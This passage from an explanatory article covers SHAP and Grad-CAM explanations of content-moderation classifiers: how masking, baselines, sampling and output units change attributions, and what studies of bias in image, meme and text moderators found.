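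People can also disagree about which properties an explanation should have. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, gives equal weight to every combination of words rather than to every order. In the example it gives "you" 0.1, "not" −0.25 and "stupid" 0.4, which sum to 0.25. A lawyer who wants the numbers to account for the whole score would reject this rule, while a developer who only wants to rank the words might not care. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which properties one prefers.

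### How to make a word absent

A classifier can't read a comment with a hole in it, so something has to take the place of each masked word. In Lundberg and Lee's theory, v(S) is a conditional expectation:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the classifier, X is a random comment and x_S is the set of visible words in the post, with their positions. If "you" and "stupid" are visible, v(S) is the average score of all comments that have those words in those positions. No platform has enough comments to compute this for every combination of visible words, so the paper simplifies the calculation in two ways. The first assumes that the parts of an input are independent, and fills the hidden positions with values drawn at random from other inputs. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so the hidden positions can be filled once with average values instead of averaging the scores over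 many random fillings.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three versions of Shapley values. Conditional values use the expectation above, interventional values fill in the hidden words without regard to the visible ones, and baseline values fill them in from a fixed reference input. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also lists three common ways to fill in the hidden words, but uses "interventional" only for filling that follows the causal structure of the data.

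The choice can determine whether a word gets any credit. Suppose a classifier gives 0.6 to every comment that contains "stupid" and 0.1 to every other comment. On this site, 10% of all comments contain "stupid", but half of the comments with "you" do. The average score is then 0.15 for all comments and 0.35 for those with "you". For the comment "you stupid", the conditional version gives "you" a value of 0.10 and "stupid" 0.35, although the classifier ignores "you". Masking with a neutral placeholder gives "you" 0 and "stupid" 0.5. The conditional values depend on how people on the site write as well as on the classifier, so they are a poor choice for anyone asking what the classifier responded to.

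In practice, text explanations use the baseline version. The shap library, the standard software for the method, replaces masked tokens with the classifier's mask token, a placeholder that BERT-type models learn to treat as a hidden word. If the model has no such token, the library inserts "..." instead. According to SHAP's documentation, the software returns a single masked text, with no averaging. A programmer could also delete the words, so that masking "not" leaves "you stupid". All three options can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which may distort the scores.

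SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a notebook in the library's documentation, shows how much the placeholder can matter. A DistilBERT classifier for film reviews gives "I like this movie." a logit of 5.16 for "positive". Replacing "like" and "this" with mask tokens lowers the logit to 0.60, while replacing both with a single "..." lowers it only to 4.22. The same two words therefore account for either 4.56 or 0.94 logits, depending on the placeholder.

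Researchers outside a company may not know which placeholder suits the model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to study five commercial moderation services, replacing words with the mask token of BERT-type models. Only Amazon had disclosed that its service ran on such models. The other four services may have processed this placeholder as odd but ordinary text.

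### The baseline sets the zero point

The baseline is the text with every word masked, and its score is the base value. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the full text's score and the base value. In the three-word example, the full comment scores 0.3, so if the fully masked comment had scored 0.3 instead of 0.1, the values would sum to zero.

Suppose the other seven scores stay the same. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, and in those orders its contribution falls by 0.2, so every value falls by 0.067. "You" drops to +0.017, "not" to −0.333 and "stupid" to +0.317. The comment and its score have not changed, so a platform with a threshold of 0.25 would still flag it. But the explanation now attributes no net toxicity to the words, and "not" has overtaken "stupid" as the word with the largest effect.

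Base values vary from text to text. In SHAP's *text plot*, a guide to the library's main display for text, one film-review classifier has base values between −2.18 and −0.72 logits for four reviews, equivalent to probabilities of 0.10 and 0.33. The empty text can differ from post to post because the number of masked tokens depends on the length of the original. An explanation that lists word values without the base value therefore leaves out part of the calculation.

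### Why software has to estimate

Each word is either visible or masked, so M words have 2^M combinations. Three words need 8 runs of the classifier, 20 words 1,048,576, and 50 words about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A small classifier that takes 2 milliseconds per text would need 35 minutes for a 20-word comment and roughly 71,000 years for a 50-word comment. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 parts.

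Some models allow a shortcut. A filter that adds up a fixed weight for each word has no interactions between words, so under the independence assumption each word's value is its weight times the difference between its count in the post and its average count. TreeSHAP computes exact values for models built from decision trees in a manageable time. For neural networks, Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers. It is much faster than masking but needs access to the model's internals, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a rule of thumb for complex architectures.

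The most direct way to estimate the values is to draw some of the M! orders at random and average the contributions. The average approaches the exact values as more orders are drawn, but it can be inaccurate when there are only a few. In the three-word example, "not" contributes 0 in three of the six orders and −0.4 or −0.6 in the others, so someone who drew only two orders might conclude that it had no effect. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn, so halving the typical error takes four times as many.

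### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee designed Kernel SHAP to get more accuracy from the same number of runs. It builds on LIME, an earlier method that masks parts of an input and fits an additive formula to the resulting scores, with weights chosen by judgement. Kernel SHAP fits the formula

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ_{i in S} φᵢ

by choosing the word values that bring g(S) as close as possible to the recorded scores v(S). It multiplies the squared error for each combination by the weight

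π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of combinations with |S| visible words. The weight is infinite for the fully masked post and for the untouched one, so the formula has to match those two scores exactly. When the fit includes every combination, the solution is the exact set of Shapley values.

For three words, the six remaining combinations all have a weight of 1/3, and the fit is easy to do by hand. Each word's initial value is the average of the rise in score when it appears alone and the drop when only that word is removed from the full comment. This gives 0.05 for "you", −0.3 for "not" and 0.35 for "stupid". These values add up to 0.1, but the exact match requires 0.2, so each word receives a third of the missing 0.1. The results are +0.083, −0.267 and +0.383, as before.

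In longer posts the weights differ greatly. For 50 words, a combination with one visible word has a weight of 0.02, and a combination with 25 has a weight of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. There are far more combinations with 25 visible words, but their weights add up to only 0.078, compared with 1 for the single-word combinations. Combinations that are nearly empty or nearly complete count most because they isolate the effect of individual words. A program limited to a few thousand runs can concentrate on these combinations.

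Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 inputs and one that used 3 of 100. Over 200 repeated estimates, it came closer to the true values than random orders did with the same number of runs. In the 2016 version of the experiment, LIME's weights reversed the direction of some effects. Both tests used tables of numbers, so they provide little evidence about how many runs a comment needs.

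A sampled estimate also depends on which combinations the program draws. The shapiq library's demonstration *plot sentiment analysis* explains the six-word sentence "I really loved this amazing film" with a budget of 50 runs, although covering all 64 combinations would have taken only 14 more. It fixes the random seed, the number that determines the draws, so that anyone can reproduce the result. A platform that shows SHAP values in an appeal would need to record the seed and the budget for the same reason.

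SHAP is slow for outside researchers to run on commercial services, which limit the number of requests. Hartmann and colleagues needed more than a million requests even though they explained only the sentences from two datasets that the five services had misclassified. For Perspective API and Microsoft's service, which accepted as few as one request per second, the SHAP analysis took two weeks of continuous requests.

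### Partition SHAP

For text, the shap library normally uses a different method, Partition SHAP, which reduces the number of combinations by grouping neighbouring words. It first arranges the tokens in a tree that roughly follows the structure of the text. The whole post splits into two parts, each part splits into two smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. Partition SHAP then treats the first two parts as players and divides the score between them, divides each part's share between the two smaller parts within it, and continues down the tree.

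The results are Owen values, which average only over orders that keep the members of each group together. Suppose the tree for the three-word comment first separates "you" from "not stupid". This rules out the two orders in which "you" arrives between the other words. Averaging the remaining four gives "you" 0.05, "not" −0.25 and "stupid" 0.40. If the tree instead first separates "you not" from "stupid", the values are 0.10, −0.25 and 0.35. Both sets sum to 0.2, so a reader can't tell from the total which tree the software used.

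According to SHAP's documentation, one advantage of this arrangement is that a group gets the credit it would have received as a single player. With the first tree, "not stupid" gets 0.15 in total, the same as if it were one word. Ordinary Shapley values give the two words 0.117 together, because they also count orders in which "you" comes between them. When words belong together, such as an insult and its negation, the group's total may be more meaningful than the individual values.

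SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes Owen values as Shapley values applied repeatedly to nested groups, but a contributor on GitHub points out that game theorists call the version with many nested levels the Winter value.

With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of doubling with each added token. A text of 50 tokens needs thousands of runs instead of 10¹⁵. In the sentiment notebook, explaining 20 reviews of at most 500 characters took about two and a half minutes, or nearly 8 seconds each. That is fast enough to explain a decision under appeal, but far too slow to explain the decision on every post on a large platform.

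The software can also reach its limit on model evaluations before it gets down to single tokens, and it then gives each remaining stretch of text a single value. In one review in the text plot guide, a stretch of 82 tokens gets +1.31 logits, the largest positive value in the review, and nobody can tell which of its words mattered. A long comment about immigration could get one high value for an entire paragraph, which would hardly help a moderator find the offending phrase.

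This also affects rankings of words across many posts. When the library compiles a ranking, it divides the value of a large unsplit group equally among its tokens. A harmless word that often appears in the same groups as an insult can therefore rise in the ranking, although the library never measured that word's effect separately.

### Reading a text plot

A SHAP text plot shows the post with coloured words below a horizontal scale that marks the base value and the final score, f(x). Red words raised the score and blue words lowered it, so in a toxicity classifier red means "more toxic". Between the two marks, each word or group has a bar whose width equals its value, and the bars together account for the whole distance. Lundberg and Lee based this design on physical forces, with red bars pushing right and blue bars left.

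When several words share one value, they form a group. The software either never split them or merged them because they strongly affected each other. One review contains the sentence "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either", and the plot gives all 13 of its tokens a single shared value of +0.98 logits. This is reasonable for a sentence with two negations, since a separate value for "crap" would be easy to misread.

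Colours are comparable between posts only if the user passes the posts to the plotting function together, which gives them all the same scale and colour range. When posts are plotted separately, their ranges can differ, so a moderator could mistake a deep red in a mild comment for strong evidence, much as with a rescaled Grad-CAM heatmap.

The reader also needs to know the unit. The notebook explains the same film reviews twice, once in probabilities and once in logits. One review calls a film entertaining and competently made, "but there is nothing that really blows you away":

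| | Probability | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.461 | −0.156 |
| "Worth" | +0.164 | +1.247 |
| "entertaining" | +0.085 | +0.964 |
| "but" | −0.114 | −1.739 |
| "nothing" | −0.111 | −1.313 |
| Final score | 0.982 | 3.980 |

The word with the largest effect on the probability is "Worth", which raises the positive score, whereas the largest effect on the logit comes from "but", which lowers it. The main cause of this difference is the curve that turns logits into probabilities, though the groupings also differ slightly between the two plots. The curve is steep around a probability of 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so a word that moves the logit from 4 to 6 changes the probability by less than 0.02.

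SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an artificial model to show how SHAP values depend on whether the output is measured in logits or probabilities. One input can add 1 to the logit, and another can add 100 but rarely does. When neither adds anything, the second input's SHAP value is larger in magnitude in logits (−6.0 against −0.5), but the first input's is larger in probabilities (−0.11 against −0.03). Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that changing the unit can change the base value, the most important input and even the sign of a value. They concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation.

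Local accuracy guarantees that SHAP values sum correctly in either probabilities or logits, although the notebook recommends logits on the grounds that probabilities are not additive and that the conversion makes the values sum correctly. A better reason to use logits is that they measure evidence evenly, so a word that makes a toxic comment more toxic does not lose its value because the score is already close to 1. Probabilities are easier for most people to understand. Either unit can show a threshold, since a probability of 0.95 is a logit of 2.94, and marking the threshold on the scale would show an appellant how far the post's score exceeded it.

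A single word's SHAP value can't be converted between logits and probability, because the same change in logits changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting score. Instead, all eight scores have to be converted before the SHAP values are calculated. For "you not stupid", recalculating from logits gives "you" 0.48, "not" −1.31 and "stupid" 2.19, which sum to 1.35.

SHAP plots do not always show whether their values are probabilities or logits. The SHAP library's wrapper for common text classifiers does not convert scores to logits by default. Yet in another build of the sentiment notebook, on the website for SHAP's community version, the same command produces a final score of 6.72. A base value or final score below 0 or above 1 cannot be a probability. If both lie between 0 and 1, the reader has to check the code.

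## What have the two methods revealed about moderation classifiers?

Researchers have mainly used Grad-CAM and SHAP to look for the causes of a classifier's mistakes. An attribution can point to a suspect feature, such as a hairstyle or a single word. To confirm that the feature caused the mistake, researchers have to change it in the input and run the classifier again, or change the training data and retrain. Several published studies of moderation models do not include such a test.

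### A gender shortcut and its repair

One of Grad-CAM's clearest successes comes from outside moderation. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses on the top 250 photographs an image search engine returned for each word. The network did well on further photographs from the search engine but got only 82% right on a separate test. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

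Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means. A rule based only on gender would have labelled 85.5% of these training photographs correctly, but only 50% on a test with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The network's 82% therefore suggests that it combined gender with other cues, perhaps clothing or equipment, though any estimate of how much it relied on each depends on the make-up of the test.

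Selvaraju and colleagues then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of photographs per profession the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a test set they describe as more balanced. If that set differed from the first one, the two percentages are not strictly comparable. But extra data cannot explain the gain, and the result is good evidence that the gender imbalance had lowered the network's accuracy.

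The heatmaps alone could not have shown that the network was relying on gender. A bright patch over a face shows only a location, and the network might have been responding to age, glasses or a surgical mask there. The researchers identified gender by examining the errors and counting the training photographs. Sorting the errors by gender would have exposed the problem without heatmaps, but someone would first have had to think of gender, and the heatmaps narrowed the search to the head.

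Moderation companies have used Grad-CAM in the same exploratory way. Hive, which sells moderation models, published a blog post called *Inside a Neural Network's Mind* (2018) with heatmaps from its classifiers for nudity, violence, drugs and other categories. The nudity and violence heatmaps marked the naked bodies and the guns, but other results were less expected. In a model that separates television shows from commercials, the heatmap centred on a person in a suit, and Hive inferred that a suit apparently indicates a show. In a model that rates attractiveness, trained on 200,000 images, the heatmaps favoured bodies over faces in mid-range shots. In a model that recognises cartoon series, the brightest area followed the character's edge and included much of the background.

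Hive did not follow up on these observations. It could have edited the suit into a T-shirt and compared the scores, or counted the suits in each half of its training data. As the vendor, Hive also selected the images, so readers cannot tell whether the suit matters in thousands of frames or only in this one. A confirmed cue is not always a fault. If most people in suits on television are presenters, a model that uses suits has learned a real correlation, and the developer has to decide whether relying on it will cause errors that matter.

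A heatmap can highlight evidence for a category that the model scored very low. In one of Hive's examples, the model gave an image 99% for alcohol and 0.4% for gambling, yet the "gambling" heatmap highlighted the gambling in the picture, much as the "tiger cat" heatmap highlighted the cat after the network had rejected that category. The code in the post discards the strength of the evidence twice, by normalising both the gradients and the finished heatmap.

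The code also starts every cell at 1 instead of 0 before adding the weighted feature maps, so a cell with slightly negative evidence ends up positive when it should be set to 0. In the earlier example of the rifle and the water pistol, Hive's code would raise the cell with the flagpole and the horn from 0 to about 14% of the maximum.

### What error counts show without a heatmap

Researchers can also find a classifier's weaknesses by counting its mistakes. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available nudity classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023. The campaign group Don't Delete Art supplied the works, and Instagram had censored more of them than any other platform. For comparison, they added 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and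 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table gives the share of each collection that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues treat all artistic nudity as safe, so they count every flagged artwork as a false positive. A platform that bans some artistic nudity would count some of those flags as correct. By their definition, Private Detector, a model from the dating app Bumble, made the fewest mistakes on art. But it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. This suggests that it is more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at recognising art, which heatmaps of individual artworks would not have revealed.

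The counts also differed between groups of images. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about the same rate. All three classifiers agreed in flagging 81 WikiArt images, which included 11 of the collection's 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova and 3 of its 54 works by Amedeo Modigliani.

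Such figures show which pictures a classifier gets wrong, but not what in the pictures caused the error. Riccio and colleagues noticed that the censored works flagged by all three models tended to show a body near the centre, with few other objects around it. Composition is only a suspected cause, since the pattern rests on five works. The three classifiers are convolutional networks, so the researchers could have applied Grad-CAM next. For a nude, though, it would most likely highlight the body, whether the picture was art or pornography and whether the score was right or wrong. A heatmap would have been more informative if it had highlighted something unexpected, such as a sofa or long hair. To test whether composition mattered, the researchers would have had to move the body off-centre, or fill in the space around it, and run the classifiers again.

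They trained all three classifiers further on most of the WikiArt nudes and the pornography. The classifiers then got more than 95% right on the images held back from those two collections, but passed only about 60% of the censored works. Private Detector's pass rate on the censored works fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. The added paintings did not teach these models to recognise contemporary art, even though adding examples had fixed the doctor and nurse classifier. One reason may be that two thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, which look more like the pornography than most paintings do.

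Riccio and colleagues conclude that the pixels may not contain enough information to separate artistic nudity from pornography. They had more success with CLIP, a model that compares images with phrases, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Adult Material". It passed 84.7% of the censored works but caught only 82.8% of the pornography. If a photograph counts as art because of who took it or where it hung, a heatmap can't show that, because the information isn't in the image.

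Error counts can also be used with heatmaps, to establish that there is a problem before anyone interprets a heatmap. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) first measured how often three NSFW image classifiers wrongly flagged people of different genders, skin tones and ages. The classifiers misflagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities, and erred more on younger people and people with lighter skin. The researchers then analysed maps of the influential pixels to look for causes.

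### Picture or text in hateful memes

A meme combines a picture with a short text, and the combination can be hateful even when each part is harmless. A classifier for memes should therefore use both. Grad-CAM seems well suited to checking whether it does, but researchers have sometimes used it only as an illustration. In *MHS-STMA*, Chhabra and Vishwakarma (2024) printed heatmaps for several memes and said they locate the relevant objects. They did not cover the highlighted regions to see whether the score changed.

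A more informative experiment in the same paper used Hateful Memes, a collection of 10,000 memes from Facebook. The full model reached an accuracy of 88%, compared with 66% for a version given only the text and 38% for one given only the picture. The last figure is odd because it is below the 50% expected from random guessing, and it needs a separate explanation.

Two other studies tried to measure how much the picture and the text each contribute, though neither used Grad-CAM. In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) computed the gradients of the score for every input, normalised them and summed them separately for picture and text. Averaged over 500 memes, the totals for four models ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 for the picture and from 3.0 to 3.2 for the text. The researchers concluded that the picture matters more.

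However, these models cut every picture into 100 regions, while the average meme had only 14 words. Hee and colleagues suggest that the models may give more weight to whichever input, image or text, has more pieces. The imbalance also affects the measurement, because 100 small gradients can add up to a large total. Dividing the totals by the number of pieces gives the average word roughly three to five times the gradient of the average region.

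Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024), in *Text or Image?*, reached the opposite conclusion using Shapley values. They studied a classifier that combines RoBERTa for text with a ResNet for pictures, and they cut each picture into about as many patches as the text had tokens. On average, the text accounted for 83% of the total. Their formula also has a weakness, because it adds up positive and negative values before comparing text and picture. A picture with one patch that strongly raises the score and another that strongly lowers it could therefore appear to contribute nothing. The two studies also examined different models, so each conclusion could be right for the model studied.

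Aggarwal and colleagues went further than others by also changing the memes. They chose 100 hateful memes with well-known figures and made harmless versions by either editing the text or replacing the person in the picture, for example putting Anne Frank in place of Adolf Hitler. A classifier that correctly interpreted both text and image should respond to either change.

The classifier trained on Hateful Memes reached a macro-F1 of .75 on the set with edited texts and .43 on the set with edited pictures. A version trained on misogynistic memes scored .39 and .17, and one trained on memes about Covid-19 and US politics scored .45 and .42. The experiment therefore supports the Shapley result clearly for two of the three training sets and barely for the third.

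A Grad-CAM heatmap shows moderators only how the picture contributed to a meme's score. If the score comes mostly from the text, the heatmap explains the smaller part of it, even if it outlines a face clearly.

### Trigger words and identity terms

A recurring suspicion is that text classifiers react to individual words regardless of how people use them. Dhara and Sheth looked for such words in a RoBERTa classifier they had trained on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of posts on news sites. On 4,000 test comments, the classifier produced 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. Only 316 of the test comments were toxic, so it missed 38% of them.

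In the false positives, SHAP highlighted trigger words, including swear words and political terms. In the false negatives, where the toxicity was indirect or rhetorical, the attributions were weak and spread out. Both patterns are plausible, but the evidence consists of selected examples. The researchers chose cases in which the classifier was confident, so the results provide little evidence about the borderline comments that a platform would send to a moderator. They also compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients between an empty text and the real one, and found that Integrated Gradients often spread attribution over more words.

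An attribution concentrated on a few words does not by itself show that the classifier made an error. SHAP also gave most of the weight to a few insulting words in a comment that the classifier correctly flagged. To tell the two cases apart, a person has to read the comment and judge whether those words justify the weight.

Dhara and Sheth could have tested their explanation by removing the word with the highest SHAP value from each of the 118 false positives, rerunning the classifier and counting how many comments fell below the threshold of 0.5. As a control, they could have removed a random word from each comment, for a total of 236 runs, which is fewer than SHAP needs for one comment of 50 tokens. If removing the trigger words brought more comments below the threshold than removing random words did, the next step would be to add harmless comments containing the trigger words to the training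 data and retrain.

Words that name a group of people are especially likely to be suspected of causing wrong flags. In one example from Hee and colleagues, a meme classifier wrongly flagged the statement that goat meat is popular in Islamic countries, and Integrated Gradients highlighted "Islamic". The model's attention weights hardly connected the word to the picture, so the researchers suspect that the bias lies in how the model processes text. The classifier also flagged a meme that joked about ordering a dishwasher and receiving a sandwich maker, with a woman in the picture. The dataset labels this meme harmless, but Hee and colleagues describe "dishwasher" as a sexist slur, so some readers would say the classifier was right to flag it.

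Hartmann and colleagues searched for trigger words on a much larger scale in their audit of five commercial services. They analysed misclassified sentences from HateXplain, which contains real posts, and ToxiGen, whose partly machine-written sentences often express hate without slurs. They grouped similar words, such as "woman" and "women", and ranked the groups by average SHAP value. The words "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" were among those that contributed most to false alarms. For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 entries were identity terms. Friendly words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful sentences that the services missed.

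An average can put a rare word at the top of such a ranking, so the ranking does not show how many errors each word caused. To estimate that, two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives alongside their SHAP plots and assigned each error to a category. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the false positives or false negatives they read for each service.

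| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False positives** | | | | | |
| Neutral sentence with an identity term | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Descriptive statement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Reply opposing hate speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Negation | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| **False negatives** | | | | | |
| Implicit hate | 23% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 24% |
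| Positive word | 4% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Negation | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% |

Coded language was the larger problem. The services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Implicit hate was the largest category of missed sentences for all five services, though for OpenAI it was only one percentage point ahead of cases where the readers were unsure.

Negation caused few of the errors, although earlier tests had found it to be a weakness of Perspective API. This does not prove that the services handle negation well, because the two collections may contain few sentences with a negation. A service could then get most of those sentences wrong, and negation would still account for a small share of its errors.

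The categories also depend on SHAP crediting the right words. When the plot of a neutral sentence highlighted only an identity term, the readers recorded the error as a reaction to that term, so if SHAP had credited the wrong word, the table would be wrong too. Because Hartmann and colleagues explained only misclassified sentences, the results do not show whether "gay" contributes less when the services classify a sentence correctly.

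### Testing the suspicion by swapping words

Hartmann and colleagues also tested the same suspicion without using SHAP. Before the SHAP analysis, they took sentences that mention a minority, replaced the word for that group with one for the corresponding majority, and compared the scores. With 34 pairs of words, this gave 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Because the rest of each sentence stayed the same, any difference in score must come from the swapped word, alone or in combination with its context.

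The swaps confirmed much of this. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores in every sample and for every service. The effect was especially strong for "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average than its majority counterpart. If a service removes sentences that score above 0.5, that increase would be enough to remove a harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.3. Differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because hateful sentences already score near the maximum and have little room to increase.

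Words for Latin American people often produced lower scores than the word for white people, which could help explain why the services miss some hate speech against Latin Americans. Google's service had wrongly flagged so many harmless sentences about Muslims that the researchers expected a large effect from the word "Muslim", but the swaps showed none. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors. A count of errors by group, or a SHAP ranking, could easily have led an auditor to blame the wrong word.

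The problem probably comes from the training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms were labeled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data could lower its error rate by treating the terms as evidence of hate speech. Outside auditors cannot check this for a commercial service, because only the provider can see the training data and retrain the model. By changing the input, auditors can show that a word raises the score, but the provider has to find out why and fix it.

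### When the real decision is out of reach

Sometimes researchers cannot query the system that made the moderation decisions. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020 that were censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia. They trained several language models to predict where a tweet had been censored. The best ones reached a weighted F1 score of about 93%. The researchers then used SHAP on one of them, Pythia 1B, to find the words and names that contributed most to its predictions for each country.

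For Germany and France, the list included the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, along with racist and anti-religious terms. For Turkey it included a television series called "After Daesh", for India a religious group known as MSG, and for Russia terms that may relate to gambling or spam. Yadav and colleagues connect these lists to political events in each country.

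But Pythia only predicts the decisions of the people and systems that censored the tweets. SHAP can show which words Pythia used to make its predictions, but those words may not be the reasons the tweets were censored. For example, it is hard to see why Germany would restrict discussion of the Kavanaugh hearings. If the accounts that posted illegal content in Germany also wrote a lot about US politics, mentions of the hearings would help a model predict censorship without having caused it. One way to examine this would be to compare tweets about the hearings from censored and uncensored accounts.

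The analysis over time has a similar limit. Yadav and colleagues counted how many different influential words appeared each year and found peaks in 2017 for Russia and Turkey, 2018 for France and Germany, and 2019 for India. They acknowledge that this count rises with the number of censored posts, so a peak may reflect only more censorship that year. They conclude that censorship is predictable but remains "largely unexplained". Swapping words in the tweets would reveal more about Pythia, but only the platform's or government's records could show why a particular tweet disappeared.

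## Does a Grad-CAM heatmap show what the classifier used?

Whether a Grad-CAM heatmap shows what the classifier used depends on the layers after the feature maps. In some networks, the heatmap matches each region's contribution to the score, except that it drops negative values. In others, it can highlight a region that lowered the score or had no effect on it.

### What averaging the gradients hides

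Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. Suppose a network has one feature map with four cells:

| Cell | Feature map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Cell-by-cell product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Top right | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients average 1, so Grad-CAM marks both top cells equally. But the pattern raises the score in the top left cell and lowers it in the top right cell. If the logit is the sum of the products in the last column, it is 4, and erasing the pattern from the top right would raise it to 6. A network could learn this rule if the feature map detects bold lettering and the lettering in the top right corner of the training images was usually a news channel's logo.

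Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies every cell by its own gradient:

S(i, j) = Σₖ ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

Their proof that this is accurate applies to networks that pass the last feature maps straight to one fully connected layer. That layer has a separate weight wₖ(i, j) for every cell, and the logit is

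z = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b

where b is a constant. The gradient for a cell is simply its weight, so S(i, j) is exactly the part of the sum that comes from position (i, j). Adding up S over all positions, plus b, gives the logit. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights with their average, which generally gives the wrong contributions if the weights vary across the map.

In networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, every cell of a map has the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing and the two methods produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet all have this design, so a platform that runs a standard ResNet-50 as its nudity classifier can ignore the averaging problem. The proof does not cover earlier layers, or networks such as VGG-16 that have several fully connected layers, so neither method comes with a guarantee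 in those cases.

Draelos and Carin tested how far the methods diverge by removing the average pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet and training both on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's heatmaps deviated from the true contributions for all 20. The researchers then showed online workers 250 pairs of heatmaps without saying which method had produced each one. For 18 of the 20 kinds, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM heatmap as the one focused on the object. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM's heatmaps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% against 29.1% for the other method).

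The less faithful method therefore looked more convincing, which is why Draelos and Carin reject overlap with the object as a test of an explanation. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an accurate heatmap highlights the tracks and overlaps little with the train.

### A strip that cannot affect the score

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use part of its input. They took a variant of VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to later layers. Because convolutions mix information between neighbouring cells, this completely cut off only the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows. The network still had the right category among its top five guesses 87% of the time.

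They then made 200 test images, each with two animals of the same kind, one of them in the dead strip. On average, Grad-CAM placed about 22% of the heatmap's magnitude (the square root of the summed squares) in the strip. A uniformly bright heatmap would have placed 49% there, so Grad-CAM made the strip dimmer but not blank. Six related methods, including Grad-CAM++, also highlighted the strip.

HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the strip, but its heatmaps were blank over 61% of the image when only 24% was cut off. The remaining blank pixels could still affect the score through neighbouring cells. An exact account of how the cells affect the score therefore doesn't show exactly which pixels affect it. The same limit applies to ResNet-50, because each cell in its late layers takes input from far outside the square it occupies in the heatmap.

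### The original evidence

When they introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues tested its faithfulness by comparing its heatmaps with occlusion maps. To make an occlusion map, a program covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how much the classifier's score falls. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering of regions and 0 means no relationship. Guided Grad-CAM reached 0.261, CAM 0.208 and guided backpropagation 0.168.

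Grad-CAM therefore did better than the older methods, but the agreement was weak. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, which can miss duplicated evidence. If two banners in the march photograph carry the same emblem, covering either one might leave the score unchanged because the other is still visible.

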